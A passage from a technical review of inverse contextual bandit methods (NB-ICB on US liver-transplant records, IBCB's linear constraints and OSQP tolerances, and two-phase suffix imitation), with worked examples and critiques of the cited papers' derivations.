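B-ICB is the better choice when the learner is an algorithm of a known type, and NB-ICB is better when the learner is a profession or an institution.

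### Thirty thousand liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues applied NB-ICB to records from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, the US organ allocation system. The data cover 308,912 patients registered for a liver between 1995 and 2020. They excluded patients who never received a transplant, cases where the patient or donor was under 18, and patients missing a value for any study feature except age. They then randomly sampled 2,500 of the remaining 31,059 transplants.

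To turn each transplant into a choice, they added two other patients who were on the waiting list when the organ arrived. Each step of the log therefore has three arms, one of which is the actual recipient. The eight features are:

- blood-group mismatch, age, and the difference in weight between donor and patient
- whether the patient was on dialysis or life support
- creatinine (a measure of kidney function), bilirubin (a waste product that a healthy liver removes) and INR (a measure of how slowly the blood clots)

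They decided against using patients' survival as the reward because they would have had to assume how much each survival or death changed the clinicians' beliefs.

A feature's *relative importance* is the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all eight weights. INR and creatinine were among the least important features in 2000. Both gained importance during the 2000s, lost some of it towards the end of the decade and gained again from 2015. Bilirubin's importance did not rise until 2008.

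Hüyük and colleagues match these movements to the history of the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which ranks patients by a formula based on creatinine, INR and bilirubin. The United States adopted it on 27 February 2002. *Liver Transplantation Update* (Dogan and Gurakar, 2015) reports that allocation previously depended on the older Child–Turcotte–Pugh score and on waiting time. MELD gives its largest weights to INR and creatinine, which fits their rise.

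Some patients, mainly those with liver cancer, are in more danger than their blood tests suggest, so their hospitals can apply for exception points. Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann (2020), in *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time Improve the Use*, report that 20–25% of recipients had exception points for one stage of liver cancer. With an exception, a patient's place in the queue does not depend on INR or creatinine. The eight features don't include exceptions, so these transplants look like choices made with little regard for the blood tests. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the later fall in importance to the growing use of exceptions.

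The rise from 2015 would then follow from new limits on exception points for liver-cancer patients. UNOS's *Revised liver policy regarding HCC exception scores* describes the change, which took effect on 8 October 2015. The change capped these patients' scores at 34 and made new applicants wait six months at their calculated score before receiving any exception points, to restore the balance with patients who had no exception.

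### What the match with history can validate

NB-ICB had no information about these policies, so the match is evidence that it can detect a change in allocation from the choices alone. The 2002 reform is the best part of the test because its date and content are on record and the predicted direction is clear. Relative importance could mislead because the shares add up to one, so a feature can gain importance simply because another loses weight. Hüyük and colleagues partly address this by reporting that the weights themselves became increasingly positive, as the MELD formula implies.

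The match is weaker evidence about causes because the policies came close together. HRSA's *Liver Timeline*, the US government's list of milestones, includes changes to allocation in 2002, 2005, 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2016. Every year from 2002 to 2018 is within two years of one of them, so a turning point at almost any date would fall near a policy change that could explain it. The 2005 rule offered livers to patients with a MELD score of 15 or more throughout a region before offering them to less urgent local patients. That alone could have raised the apparent weight on INR and creatinine. In 2016 the MELD calculation began to include serum sodium, which is not among the eight features. With about 100 sampled choices a year, NB-ICB is unlikely to separate the effect of that change from the effect of the cap introduced a few months earlier.

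Hüyük and colleagues say that an auditor should have a hypothesis, including the date of the expected change, before running the method, and that it would not be valid to "fish for and explain any trends found". Their own explanation of the bilirubin trend comes close to doing this. MELD includes bilirubin, so bilirubin's importance should have risen after 2002. When it did not rise until 2008, they suggested that bilirubin's smaller weight in the formula began to matter only once patients had become sicker. This may be true, but they did not predict it, and they offer it as something to investigate.

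INR's weight in 2000 is also a little odd. It was the least important of the eight features, yet *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* explains that the older score already included bilirubin and INR, so only creatinine, of the three blood tests, was new in 2002. INR's low rank may be due to waiting time, which Hüyük and colleagues describe elsewhere in their paper as the dominant factor before MELD. Waiting time is not one of the features in this study, so the weights for the early years describe only secondary considerations. They may also be distorted if sicker patients had typically waited for less time.

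The study's selection of alternative patients raises a similar problem. The two alternatives came from the waiting list, but the paper doesn't mention matching them by location, and for most of this period a liver went first to patients near the donor. Many of the alternatives may never have been in line for the organ, so a change in the geographical rules could shift the estimated weights even if no clinician had changed their mind.

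Even a perfect match wouldn't test whether anyone learned from outcomes. After 2002, a published formula largely decided who was offered a liver, so the rise of INR and creatinine shows people following a new rule. The match also can't support B-ICB's estimates of θ∗, since NB-ICB doesn't produce any.

The same records allow several further checks. The MELD formula weights the logarithms of INR, creatinine and bilirubin in the ratio 1.17 to 1 to 0.39, so an observer who uses the same logarithms could test whether the recovered weights for patients without exceptions have that ratio. To see how large a trend can arise by chance, the observer could shuffle the order of the 2,500 choices and run NB-ICB again. The study also lacks a baseline on the real data. The full set of transplants has about 1,200 choices a year, enough to fit B-IRL to each year separately. If those yearly fits showed the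 same rise and fall, the random walk would have added little.

Prediction would be a more general test. *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits* proposes two ways to choose among models of a learner: a hold-out procedure and a criterion similar to AIC, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Both allow for choices that depend on one another and behaviour that changes over time, and their error bounds are close to those for independent data. Applying the AIC-like criterion to B-ICB would be laborious, because computing the likelihood of the choices requires averaging over all the rewards the learner might have received.

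## Turning recorded choices into linear constraints: the batched method

B-ICB is slow because it samples a plausible value for every reward the observer didn't see. The *inverse batched contextual bandit* (IBCB) of Xu and colleagues replaces each unseen reward with its expected value under θ∗. The reward parameters are then the only unknowns, so a log of 20,000 choices among arms with ten features has ten unknowns. Each choice becomes a set of linear inequalities in these parameters, and a standard solver searches for the shortest parameter vector that satisfies them all.

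### From a choice to an inequality

The observer needs the whole log from the first step, the points where the batches begin and end, and the learner's λ and α. During batch n, a LinUCB learner scores every arm with the same ridge estimate, θ_n = Ψ_n⁻¹b_n. Here Ψ_n = λI + G_n, where G_n is the sum of xxᵀ over the contexts x of the arms the learner chose in earlier batches. An arm with context x gets an exploration bonus of α·w_n(x), where w_n(x) = √(xᵀΨ_n⁻¹x) is the arm's *width*.

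If the learner took the arm with context x_c and rejected the arm with context x_k, then the chosen arm scored at least as high:

⟨x_c, θ_n⟩ + α·w_n(x_c) ≥ ⟨x_k, θ_n⟩ + α·w_n(x_k)

Collecting the bonuses on the right gives

⟨x_c − x_k, Ψ_n⁻¹b_n⟩ ≥ α·(w_n(x_k) − w_n(x_c))

The observer can compute everything here except b_n, the sum of r_s x_s over earlier steps. Under the linear model, the reward r_s is ⟨x_s, θ∗⟩ on average, so the expected value of b_n is G_nθ∗. Xu and colleagues make this substitution and obtain

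⟨x_c − x_k, Ψ_n⁻¹G_nθ∗⟩ ≥ α·(w_n(x_k) − w_n(x_c))

IBCB models learning on both sides of each constraint. The widths on the right shrink as the learner gains experience. On the left, Ψ_n⁻¹G_n shrinks θ∗ towards zero by the average amount that the ridge penalty shrinks the learner's estimate. This shrinkage matters most early in the log, when the learner has little data.

A choice among M arms gives M − 1 inequalities, one for each rejected arm. The first batch gives none, because the learner has no rewards yet and its choices don't depend on θ∗. The main logs of Xu and colleagues have 20 batches of 1,000 choices among ten arms, so the last 19 batches give 171,000 inequalities.

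### The shortest vector that fits

Many vectors may satisfy the inequalities. IBCB picks the one that solves

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to every inequality

This is a *quadratic programme*, meaning that the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. It has no local minima other than the global minimum, and if any vectors satisfy the constraints, exactly one of them is the shortest.

In the earlier example of sports and science articles, the contexts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we now set λ = 1 and α = 0.4. The learner has shown sports three times and science once, so Ψ_n = diag(4, 2) and G_n = diag(3, 1). On average, the learner's estimates are 3/4 of the true weight for sports and 1/2 for science. The widths are 1/√4 = 0.500 for sports and 1/√2 = 0.707 for science.

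If the learner next shows sports, the inequality is

0.75θ₁ − 0.5θ₂ ≥ 0.4 × (0.707 − 0.500) = 0.083

The shortest vector that satisfies it points along (0.75, −0.5), and its length makes the two sides equal. The solution is about (0.077, −0.051).

If the learner shows science instead, the inequality reverses to 0.75θ₁ − 0.5θ₂ ≤ 0.083. The zero vector satisfies this, so IBCB returns zero. Science had the larger bonus, which explains the choice without any preference. The choice still limits how far sports can lead science, but this limit affects the solution only if other choices would push the estimate past it.

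*Inverse optimisation*, the field that infers an objective from decisions someone has already optimised, has a similar problem, because every decision is optimal if every cost is zero. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) adds a constraint that fixes the size of the cost vector. For a LinUCB learner, IBCB needs no such constraint as long as the learner sometimes takes an arm with a smaller bonus than an arm it rejected.

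For the two choices in the first section's sports-and-science table, IBCB nearly recovers the difference between the weights but not their level. The example used α = 1 and true weights of (0.6, 0.5). The early choice of science gives the constraint 0.89θ₁ − 0.75θ₂ ≤ 0.167, and the late choice of sports gives 0.99θ₁ − 0.96θ₂ ≥ 0.1. The true weights satisfy both. IBCB's answer is (0.052, −0.050), which puts sports ahead by 0.103, close to the true lead of 0.1. But both weights are far too low, and one is negative, which is impossible for a click rate. The choices contain little information about the overall level of the rewards, so the minimum-norm objective centres the weights on zero. More varied contexts would help, because comparisons between many different pairs of arms constrain the weights in more directions.

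The close match in the lead is partly luck, because IBCB puts the lead near the smallest value the choices allow, and the true lead happened to be near that minimum. In general, if θ∗ satisfies every constraint, the solution cannot be longer than θ∗ and will usually be shorter.

### Changing the assumed α

The observer rarely knows α, but a wrong positive value changes only the length of the solution, not its direction. Suppose θ solves the programme for some α, and multiply α by a positive constant c. The right side of every inequality is also multiplied by c, so cθ satisfies the new inequalities exactly when θ satisfied the old ones. Lengths scale by the same factor, so cθ is the new shortest vector, and the solution is proportional to the assumed α. In the worked example, raising α from 0.4 to 1 changes the solution from (0.077, −0.051) to (0.191, −0.127).

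This explains why the assumed α mostly affected the length of the recovered vector in the sensitivity test of Xu and colleagues. With an exact solver, it would affect only the length. On the noise-free synthetic log, BT-Fitness was identical to three decimal places for every α up to 1.2, then rose by 0.003 at 1.5, where the solver's accuracy settings changed. Any such variation comes from solver error, since the exact solutions point in the same direction for every α. An observer can therefore solve the programme once with α = 1 and rescale the answer.

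The paper's main IBCB scores match those for an assumed α of 1, but the learner's α was 0.4, which the sensitivity test did not include. An exact solution for α = 1 is 2.5 times as long as the solution for α = 0.4. Overstating α may have helped because the minimum-norm solution is otherwise too short. This would explain why OL-Fitness kept rising as the assumed α moved further from 0.4.

### What a choice reveals about the missing rewards

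The weakest step in the derivation is replacing b_n with its expected value. The original inequality holds for the rewards the learner actually received, and the observer knows this only from the learner's choice. Observing that choice changes the expected rewards.

Suppose an article has a true click rate of 0.5, and a learner shows it once, then a second time if and only if the first visitor clicks. If the log contains two showings, the first visitor must have clicked, so the expected number of clicks is 1.5, but IBCB would substitute 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the log contains one showing, there were no clicks, but IBCB would substitute 0.5.

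The same rule makes the learner's own average too low. The average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.375. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that averages are biased downwards whenever the data collection meets certain natural conditions. The learner collects less data from an arm after unlucky early rewards, so the low average is less likely to be corrected, but it collects more after lucky ones, which brings the high average back down.

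B-ICB takes this into account, because it also uses later behaviour when it fills in a missing reward. IBCB uses only the environment's prediction.

Large batches reduce the problem only if one arm is clearly better, even though the noise in the learner's estimate averages out over many rewards. Suppose the learner's first batch shows sports three times as often as science, α is 0.4, and each reward has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, about the same as that of a click with a 50% chance of occurring. The table gives the probability that the learner's next choice produces an inequality that the true parameters violate.

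| First batch (sports / science) | θ∗ = (0.6, 0.5) | θ∗ = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1 | 36% | 45% |
| 300 / 100 | 7% | 41% |
| 3,000 / 1,000 | practically 0% | 39% |

If the sports article is better by 0.1, a batch of 4,000 choices is extremely unlikely to produce a false inequality. But noise determines the choice at any batch size if the articles are equally good, because the bonuses shrink as fast as the noise does.

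Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, found a similar divide for analysts who do see the rewards. They keep the number of batches fixed, let the batches grow and require the learner to keep exploring a little. If the arms differ, the share of each batch that goes to each arm becomes predictable, and the errors of ordinary least squares approach a normal distribution. If the arms are equally good, the shares still depend on noise in earlier rewards, and the errors don't become normal, even with only two batches. Zhang and colleagues propose a batched version of least squares that is reliable in both cases, but it needs the rewards, so IBCB's observer can't use it.

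Reliable constraints can also be uninformative. After 3,000 showings of sports and 1,000 of science, choosing sports implies only that its lead is at least about 0.005, while the true lead is 0.1. The shortest vector puts the lead at that minimum. Close choices between arms give much tighter bounds on the parameters, but noise is most likely to decide those choices. Large batches therefore help IBCB find the direction of θ∗ more than its length.

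The amount of noise relative to α also matters. If we treat the earlier choices as fixed, the noise in an arm's estimated reward has a standard deviation of at most σ·w_n(x), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single reward. The bonus is α·w_n(x), so the standard deviation is at most σ/α times the bonus, whatever the batch size. Xu and colleagues used noise of 0.1 or less in their synthetic tests with α = 0.4, so this ratio was at most 0.25. Those tests are mild, since clicks at a rate near 50% could raise the ratio to 1.25.

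The synthetic tests, however, violate the linear model. Their expected reward is sigmoid(⟨w, x⟩), where w is a vector of true weights and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An arm with ⟨w, x⟩ = 0 has an expected reward of 0.5, but the linear model predicts zero. No θ∗ reproduces these rewards exactly, so the substitution is wrong even in the noise-free tests.

### Conflicting constraints and a loose solver

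False inequalities can contradict true ones, and an exact solver can then return a strange answer. Suppose α = 0.4, and the learner shows sports after 300 showings of sports and 100 of science. Later, after 400 and 200 showings, it shows science. The two inequalities are

0.9967θ₁ − 0.9901θ₂ ≥ 0.0167

0.9975θ₁ − 0.9950θ₂ ≤ 0.0082

Roughly, the two inequalities require sports to lead by at least 0.017 and by at most 0.008. Noisy clicks probably changed the learner's estimates between the two choices. IBCB has no term for noise, so it can satisfy both inequalities only by using the small differences between the coefficients. The shortest vector that does so is (2.08, 2.08), which implies that each visitor clicks on each article about twice. With more choices and more features, it may be impossible to satisfy all the constraints.

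In practice, Xu and colleagues solve the programme approximately with OSQP, a free solver that Stellato, Banjac and colleagues (2017) describe in *OSQP*. It minimises ½xᵀPx + qᵀx subject to l ≤ Ax ≤ u. For IBCB, x is the parameter vector θ, P is the identity matrix, q is zero, and each row of A contains the coefficients of one inequality. The lower limits l are the bonus differences, and there are no upper limits.

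OSQP keeps a second vector, z, which always stays within the limits. It alternates between solving a system of linear equations and moving z to the nearest permitted point, and over many rounds Ax and z come together. The matrix in the linear system stays the same in almost every round, so the solver does the expensive part of the calculation only once or a few times. It stops when two errors are small enough. One is the largest gap between Ax and z, which shows how badly the answer misses a constraint. The other, the *dual residual*, tests whether the answer is the best one available. For the constraints, the permitted miss is

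ε_abs + ε_rel × (the largest absolute entry in Ax or z)

Both tolerances default to 0.001, which Stellato and colleagues call the low-accuracy setting in their benchmarks. Xu and colleagues set both to 0.08 and raise them to 0.8 if the solver doesn't converge.

These tolerances are large for this problem. The zero vector violates the worked example's constraint by 0.083, which is within the permitted 0.087, so it would pass the test. In the synthetic data, where the true weights are all about 0.1, the predicted rewards of neighbouring arms differ by about 0.4, and those of the best and worst arms by 3.6. At a tolerance of 0.08, the solver may stop with constraints violated by up to 0.37, nearly the gap between neighbouring arms. At 0.8, the limit is 3.7, more than the gap between the best and worst arms. The dual residual limit is no stricter, since at 0.08 it allows up to 0.088 for each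 weight, although the weights are only about 0.1.

The solver may do better than these limits require, since the directions it recovered barely changed with α. But when the constraints conflict, the answer also depends on the solver's starting point, step size and stopping time. Xu and colleagues found that OSQP failed to converge for some MovieLens logs with α = 1.2, and they recommend looser tolerances when α is large.

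Loosening the tolerances also discards a useful warning that the constraints conflict. Stellato and colleagues explain that when no vector satisfies every constraint, the differences between successive OSQP iterates converge even though the iterates themselves don't. These differences provide a *certificate of infeasibility*, a set of weights on the constraints that makes the unknowns cancel and leaves a false statement. If the coefficients in the example had all been exactly 1, adding the two inequalities would have given 0 ≥ 0.0085. An observer could use the certificate to find which choices conflict and whether they come from the same few batches.

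A more principled remedy would be to let each inequality fail at a price. The observer adds a slack variable ξ_i ≥ 0 to each constraint i and solves

minimise ½‖θ‖² + C·Σξ_i subject to (left side)_i ≥ (right side)_i − ξ_i

Support vector machines handle misclassified examples in the same way. This programme always has a solution, and OSQP can solve it at tight tolerances. The constant C sets how heavily a violation is penalised, and the observer could choose it by comparing how well different values predict held-out choices in the last batch. The scaling result then changes, because multiplying α by c leaves the direction unchanged only if the observer also multiplies C by c.

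The inverse optimisation literature treats inconsistent choices as a separate problem. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) tests methods on an expert who makes 100 decisions, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation 0.05 in every entry of a ten-entry cost vector, so most probably no single cost vector explains all 100. A batched learner is harder to handle because one error in its estimate affects every choice in the batch. With 1,000 choices in a batch, the observer might see hundreds of similar false inequalities, and a method that averages over choices would wrongly count them as strong evidence.

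### Thompson sampling and the shared random number

Xu and colleagues present IBCB as a single framework for LinUCB and Thompson sampling. A batched Thompson sampler draws a parameter vector

θ̃ = θ_n + αBz, where BBᵀ = Ψ_n⁻¹

and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each feature. An arm with context x then scores ⟨x, θ_n⟩ + α·xᵀBz. For any one arm, as the first section noted, the random part is equivalent to the exploration bonus times a standard normal number. Theorem 1 in the paper therefore rewrites the learner's rule as taking the arm with the highest

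⟨x, θ_n⟩ + α·w_n(x)·z

where z is now a single standard normal number.

The proof shows that every arm's score has the right distribution on its own. A choice depends on differences between scores, though, and these come out wrong because the formula uses the same z for every arm. In the worked example, the two articles' scores under true Thompson sampling differ by a random amount with standard deviation

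α√((x₁ − x₂)ᵀΨ_n⁻¹(x₁ − x₂)) = 0.4 × √(1/4 + 1/2) = 0.346

With one shared number, most of the randomness cancels, so the standard deviation is only 0.4 × (0.707 − 0.500) = 0.083. If the learner's estimate puts sports ahead by 0.2, a true Thompson sampler still shows science 28% of the time, while the shared-number rule shows it 0.8% of the time. Before any rewards arrive, both articles have an estimate of zero and a width of 1, so a Thompson sampler shows each half the time, but the shared-number rule produces a tie on every step.

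The rule in Theorem 1 describes a different algorithm, which Vaswani, Mehrabian and colleagues (2019) study as RandUCB in *Old Dog Learns New Tricks*. By default, their version draws only positive numbers from a limited range and uses each one for all the arms. They note that, without contexts, Thompson sampling with normal beliefs needs a separate draw for each arm. In the simulations without contexts, sharing the number improved RandUCB's performance, and RandUCB had lower regret than Thompson sampling in every setting. With contexts, Thompson sampling falls between sharing one number and drawing separately for each arm. It draws one vector for all the arms, so only arms with similar contexts get similar random boosts.

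The error in the theorem does little direct harm to IBCB, because the next step removes the random term. Xu and colleagues take the expectation over z, which is zero, and set the right side of every inequality to zero:

⟨x_c − x_k, Ψ_n⁻¹G_nθ⟩ ≥ 0

They would have reached the same inequality with the correct joint distribution, since its random part also averages zero. But this average, like the expected rewards, applies only before the observer has seen the choice. When the sampler shows science although sports leads by 0.2, the random draw must have favoured science by at least 0.2, and on average it did so by about 0.4. Under the inequality, the choice instead counts as evidence that the learner expected more from science. In this example, 28% of the sampler's choices would produce an inequality in the wrong direction.

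With zero on the right, the zero vector satisfies every inequality, and it is also the shortest vector there is. Xu and colleagues prevent this solution by replacing the zero with a small positive constant ε, set to 0.01 for the synthetic data and 0.001 for MovieLens. (They write the programme with "≤" and the signs reversed. In that form a positive ε would still allow the zero vector, so the constant should be negative there. This is presumably a slip in the text.)

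For Thompson sampling, IBCB is therefore very close to a baseline from an earlier section, the support vector machine trained on differences between chosen and rejected contexts. Once the learner has plenty of data on every feature, Ψ_n⁻¹G_n is nearly the identity matrix, and the programme becomes a support vector machine that allows no errors, which finds the shortest θ with ⟨x_c − x_k, θ⟩ ≥ ε for every choice. The model no longer includes exploration. The length of the exact solution, if one exists, is proportional to ε, so it contains no information about the size of the rewards.

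The solver's tolerance is also 8 times ε on the synthetic data. On MovieLens, where Xu and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.3 for this learner, it is 300 times ε. The zero vector would pass the test in both cases, so the length of the reported vector probably depends heavily on how the solver happened to stop. Xu and colleagues suggest that IBCB matched the Thompson sampler's final policy less well than B-IRL did on MovieLens because IBCB ignores the randomness.

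An observer could keep the idea of substituting expected rewards and model the random draws properly. For two arms, the probability that a Thompson sampler prefers x_c to x_k is approximately

Φ( ⟨x_c − x_k, Ψ_n⁻¹G_nθ⟩ / (α√((x_c − x_k)ᵀΨ_n⁻¹(x_c − x_k))) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Fitting θ by maximum likelihood is then a probit regression, which has no separate local peaks and allows for surprising choices. If the learner in the example showed sports on 72% of the steps in a batch, the fitted lead in its estimates would be 0.346 × Φ⁻¹(0.72), or 0.20. The 28% of choices that contradict each other under IBCB would here determine the size of the lead.

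With more than two arms, the observer would have to compute the choice probabilities by simulation. The estimate would still not use the information in the choices about the noise in earlier rewards. Petriconi and colleagues use the same kind of evidence when they count choices within a batch, but the probit model also works when the contexts change at every step.

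## Discarding the early part of the log: suffix imitation

Kong and colleagues discard the learner's early choices, which Xu and colleagues use as constraints. Their method, *Two-Phase Suffix Imitation*, drops the first T choices from a log of N (the *burn-in*) and imitates the remaining L = N − T. The observer doesn't need to know the learner's λ, exploration bonus or update rule, but has to assume that the learner was choosing well by step T.

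The observer considers every policy that picks the arm with the highest ⟨x, θ⟩, and looks for the θ that minimises

(1/L) Σ 1[arm picked by θ ≠ logged arm]

where the sum runs over the steps after T. This is the *0–1 loss*. Each disagreement with the learner costs 1, however poorly θ rates the logged arm.

### From copying the learner to finding the best arm

The proof assumes that after the burn-in, in every context, the learner picks a suboptimal arm with probability at most η(T). This limit is below one half and never rises as T grows. Conditions of this kind go by the name of Massart noise, and Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, analyse the version for two classes. The argument then has three steps:

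1. Predictive regret is at most twice the *true error*, the share of contexts on which the recovered θ̂ picks a suboptimal arm, because no mistake can cost more than 2.
2. The true error is at most the *excess imitation error* divided by 1 − 2η(T). The excess imitation error is how much more often θ̂ disagrees with the learner than θ∗ does. Where θ̂ picks a wrong arm, the learner picks the best arm with probability at least 1 − η and that wrong arm with probability at most η. On such contexts θ̂ therefore disagrees with the learner more often than θ∗ does, by at least (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η.
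3. With enough choices, every linear policy's observed disagreement rate is within some small ε of its expected value. Since θ̂ has the lowest observed rate, its excess imitation error is at most 2ε.

The second step multiplies the excess imitation error by 1/0.8 = 1.25 when η = 0.1 and by 5 when η = 0.4. An excess of 0.04 therefore allows a true error of 0.05 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

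With many arms, the condition is stricter than it needs to be. If the learner picks the best arm 40% of the time and no other arm more than 10%, then η is 0.6 and the theorem doesn't apply. But θ̂ still minimizes its expected disagreement with the learner by picking the best arm, since any other pick raises that disagreement by at least 0.3.

Putting the steps together, Kong and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ

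predictive regret ≤ C/(1 − 2η(T)) · √( (d ln K · ln L + ln(1/δ)) / L )

where d is the number of features, K is the number of arms and C is a constant they don't specify. The bound describes how the error shrinks but guarantees little for logs of ordinary length. In their largest simulation, with 50 features, 200 arms and 6,019 choices after the cut, the steps of the proof give a limit of about 1.75 even for a learner that makes no mistakes, if the unstated constants are about 1. The limit falls to 0.4, the regret from picking arms at random, only after roughly 160,000 late choices.

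### The trade-off in choosing T

Cutting the log later leaves the observer with fewer choices, but they contain less error. Kong and colleagues bound η(T) by a constant divided by √T. The table applies this form to logs of 10,000 choices from each of two hypothetical learners, a fast one with η = 2/√T and a slow one with η = 20/√T. The penalty is the bound relative to the bound for 10,000 error-free choices, ignoring the logarithm of L.

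| Choices dropped | Fast learner: η | Penalty | Slow learner: η | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 1.28 | above 0.5 | no guarantee |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | **1.21** | 0.50 | no guarantee |
| 3,981 | 0.03 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 3.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 0.28 | **3.26** |
| 9,000 | 0.02 | 3.30 | 0.21 | 5.47 |

Cutting too early is worse than cutting too late for a slow learner, while a wide range of cuts works nearly as well as the best one for a fast learner. Kong and colleagues recommend T = N^0.9, which is 3,981 here and comes within 15% of the best cut for both learners. The rule drops half of a log of 1,000 choices, 40% of a log of 10,000 and a quarter of a log of a million.

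Since the dropped share goes to zero, L grows almost as fast as N. Any cut of N^α, with α between 0 and 1, therefore gives a regret of order √(d ln K/N), up to logarithmic factors. Kong and colleagues point out that this matches the usual 1/√N rate of a learner that sees its rewards.

The comparison favours the observer, though, because the observer's result assumes a minimum gap between the best arm and the rest, an assumption the learner's 1/√N rate doesn't need. *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) bounds LinUCB's regret over the steps where the gap is at least ε, and the bound grows only like (ln N)²/ε. With a minimum gap, the learner's average regret therefore falls almost as fast as 1/N. The observer's bound may be pessimistic too. Massart and Nédélec prove that minimising 0–1 loss with two classes reaches a rate of about 1/N when η stays away from one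 half, but their result is for independent examples, and a learner's choices depend on its past.

### What Kong and colleagues minimised, and what they found

Finding the θ with the fewest disagreements is hard. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020) notes that without assumptions about the data, even getting within a constant factor of the lowest error is NP-hard. In their experiments, Kong and colleagues instead minimised the softmax loss plus a small penalty on the squared length of θ. This is B-IRL applied to the late choices, with a Gaussian prior and a single best estimate instead of posterior samples.

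The proof doesn't cover this substitute. Kong and colleagues cite a general result that a low softmax loss implies a low 0–1 loss, but that result compares the fit with the best scoring function of any shape, whereas the scores here must be linear. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) proves that, for linear classifiers under Massart noise, minimising a convex substitute can fail to give a useful classifier, even when the classes are well separated. The substitute works if the error rate is the same in every context.

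A learner's late mistakes are probably less harmful than those in the proof, because they cluster where two arms are almost equally good, and the softmax model gives mistakes there a high probability. Early exploration does more harm. If one of two arms is better by 5 units under θ and the learner explores the other, the softmax loss for that choice is 5.0, compared with 0.007 for choosing the better arm. The 0–1 loss counts every disagreement equally. An observer who uses the softmax loss therefore has more reason to discard the early choices than the theorem implies.

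The simulations used LinUCB with α = 0.1 and Thompson sampling, with 20 or 50 features, 50, 100 or 200 arms, 10,000 steps and reward noise of 0.1. Kong and colleagues compared three cuts:

- no burn-in
- T = N^0.9
- the "oracle" cut, which they found by trying many values of T and keeping the one with the lowest error

As the burn-in got longer, predictive regret and direction error both fell and then rose, for both learners and all six combinations of features and arms. The observer's direction error stayed above the learner's without a burn-in, but was similar or lower with the oracle cut. The N^0.9 rule gave erratic results on short logs, but on long ones it was clearly better than no burn-in and close to the oracle.

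The oracle result overstates how well the method would do in practice, because finding that cut requires θ∗, and the lowest of many noisy errors is partly luck. Kong and colleagues report these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They also don't run any other inverse method on the same logs. The curves are a little odd, too. With 50 features, the axis marks for direction error run from 0.3 to 1, but ridge regression on 10,000 rewards with this little noise should have a direction error of at most about 0.05. Either the simulation differed from its description or the learner's curve shows something other than its ridge estimate.

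The Thompson sampler is a demanding test of the theory. Its random draws are about seven times as wide as LinUCB's bonus in the setting with 50 features. By a rough calculation from the stated settings, they add noise of about 0.05 to each arm's score even at the end of the log. With 200 arms, the best arm scores only about 0.05 higher than the second-best on average, so the sampler should choose a worse arm in at least 30% of late rounds. Suffix imitation can still work because those mistakes are spread over many arms.

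### Average mistakes and mistakes in every context

To show that η(T) becomes small, Kong and colleagues start from the learner's regret. If every mistake adds at least the minimum gap to the regret, the number of mistakes is at most the total regret divided by that gap. This bounds the average mistake rate up to step T, but the proof needs a bound for every later step and every context.

They assume that the error rate never rises in later steps. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that low regret doesn't imply this. UCB learners whose bonus contains the logarithm of time keep returning to poor arms forever.

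A constant α can also produce very late mistakes. Suppose the sports and science articles again have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, with α = 1, no ridge penalty and rewards that always equal their averages. After 98 showings, science has a score of 0.5 + 1/√98 = 0.6010. It is not shown again until the score for sports falls below that, which takes about 970,000 showings of sports. Showing science then still lowers the expected click rate by 0.1, as it did at the start. For learners that eliminate arms, Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected reward lost by any choice at step t is at most of order 1/√t, so the late choices of these learners are better suited to suffix imitation.

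Rare late mistakes hardly affect a fit to thousands of choices, so the problem with contexts is more serious. Suppose θ∗ = (0.6, 0.5) and a learner freezes its estimate at (0.6, 0.4) after exploring for a while. It chooses between two arms, and the difference between their contexts is equally likely to point in any direction. The two vectors are 6.1 degrees apart, so the learner picks the wrong arm in 6.1/180 = 3.4% of contexts. It is wrong every time in those contexts, so the observer will learn to make the same mistakes however long the log is.

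The error rate in each context might well be below one half when averaged over many runs of the learner. But the observer has only one log, in which the learner's mistakes all come from the same slightly wrong estimate. Kong and colleagues ignore this and treat the late choices as if they came from one fixed distribution that meets their noise condition.

A simpler argument avoids both problems. If θ̂ picks a wrong arm, either it disagrees with the learner or the learner is wrong too. Write η̄ for the learner's average mistake rate after the cut. The imitation error of θ∗ is η̄, so that of θ̂ is at most η̄ + 2ε, and therefore

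true error ≤ 2η̄ + 2ε

The learner's mistakes now add to the observer's error instead of multiplying it, so the observer isn't guaranteed to do better than the learner. This argument doesn't need a limit for each step or context. With a minimum gap, η̄ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, which gives the rate Kong and colleagues claim.

However, the same argument works without a burn-in, because the average mistake rate over the whole log also shrinks like 1/√N. The theory therefore doesn't show that discarding early choices improves the rate. The reasons to discard them are the simulation results, the harm that exploration does to the softmax fit, and the lower mistake rate among later choices in a log of limited length.

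Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, reach a compatible result in robotics. Their imitator trains on advice from a supervisor that is still improving, and it never discards the early advice. They prove that the imitator's average performance nevertheless approaches that of the best policy, as judged by the final supervisor.

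### When two arms are nearly tied

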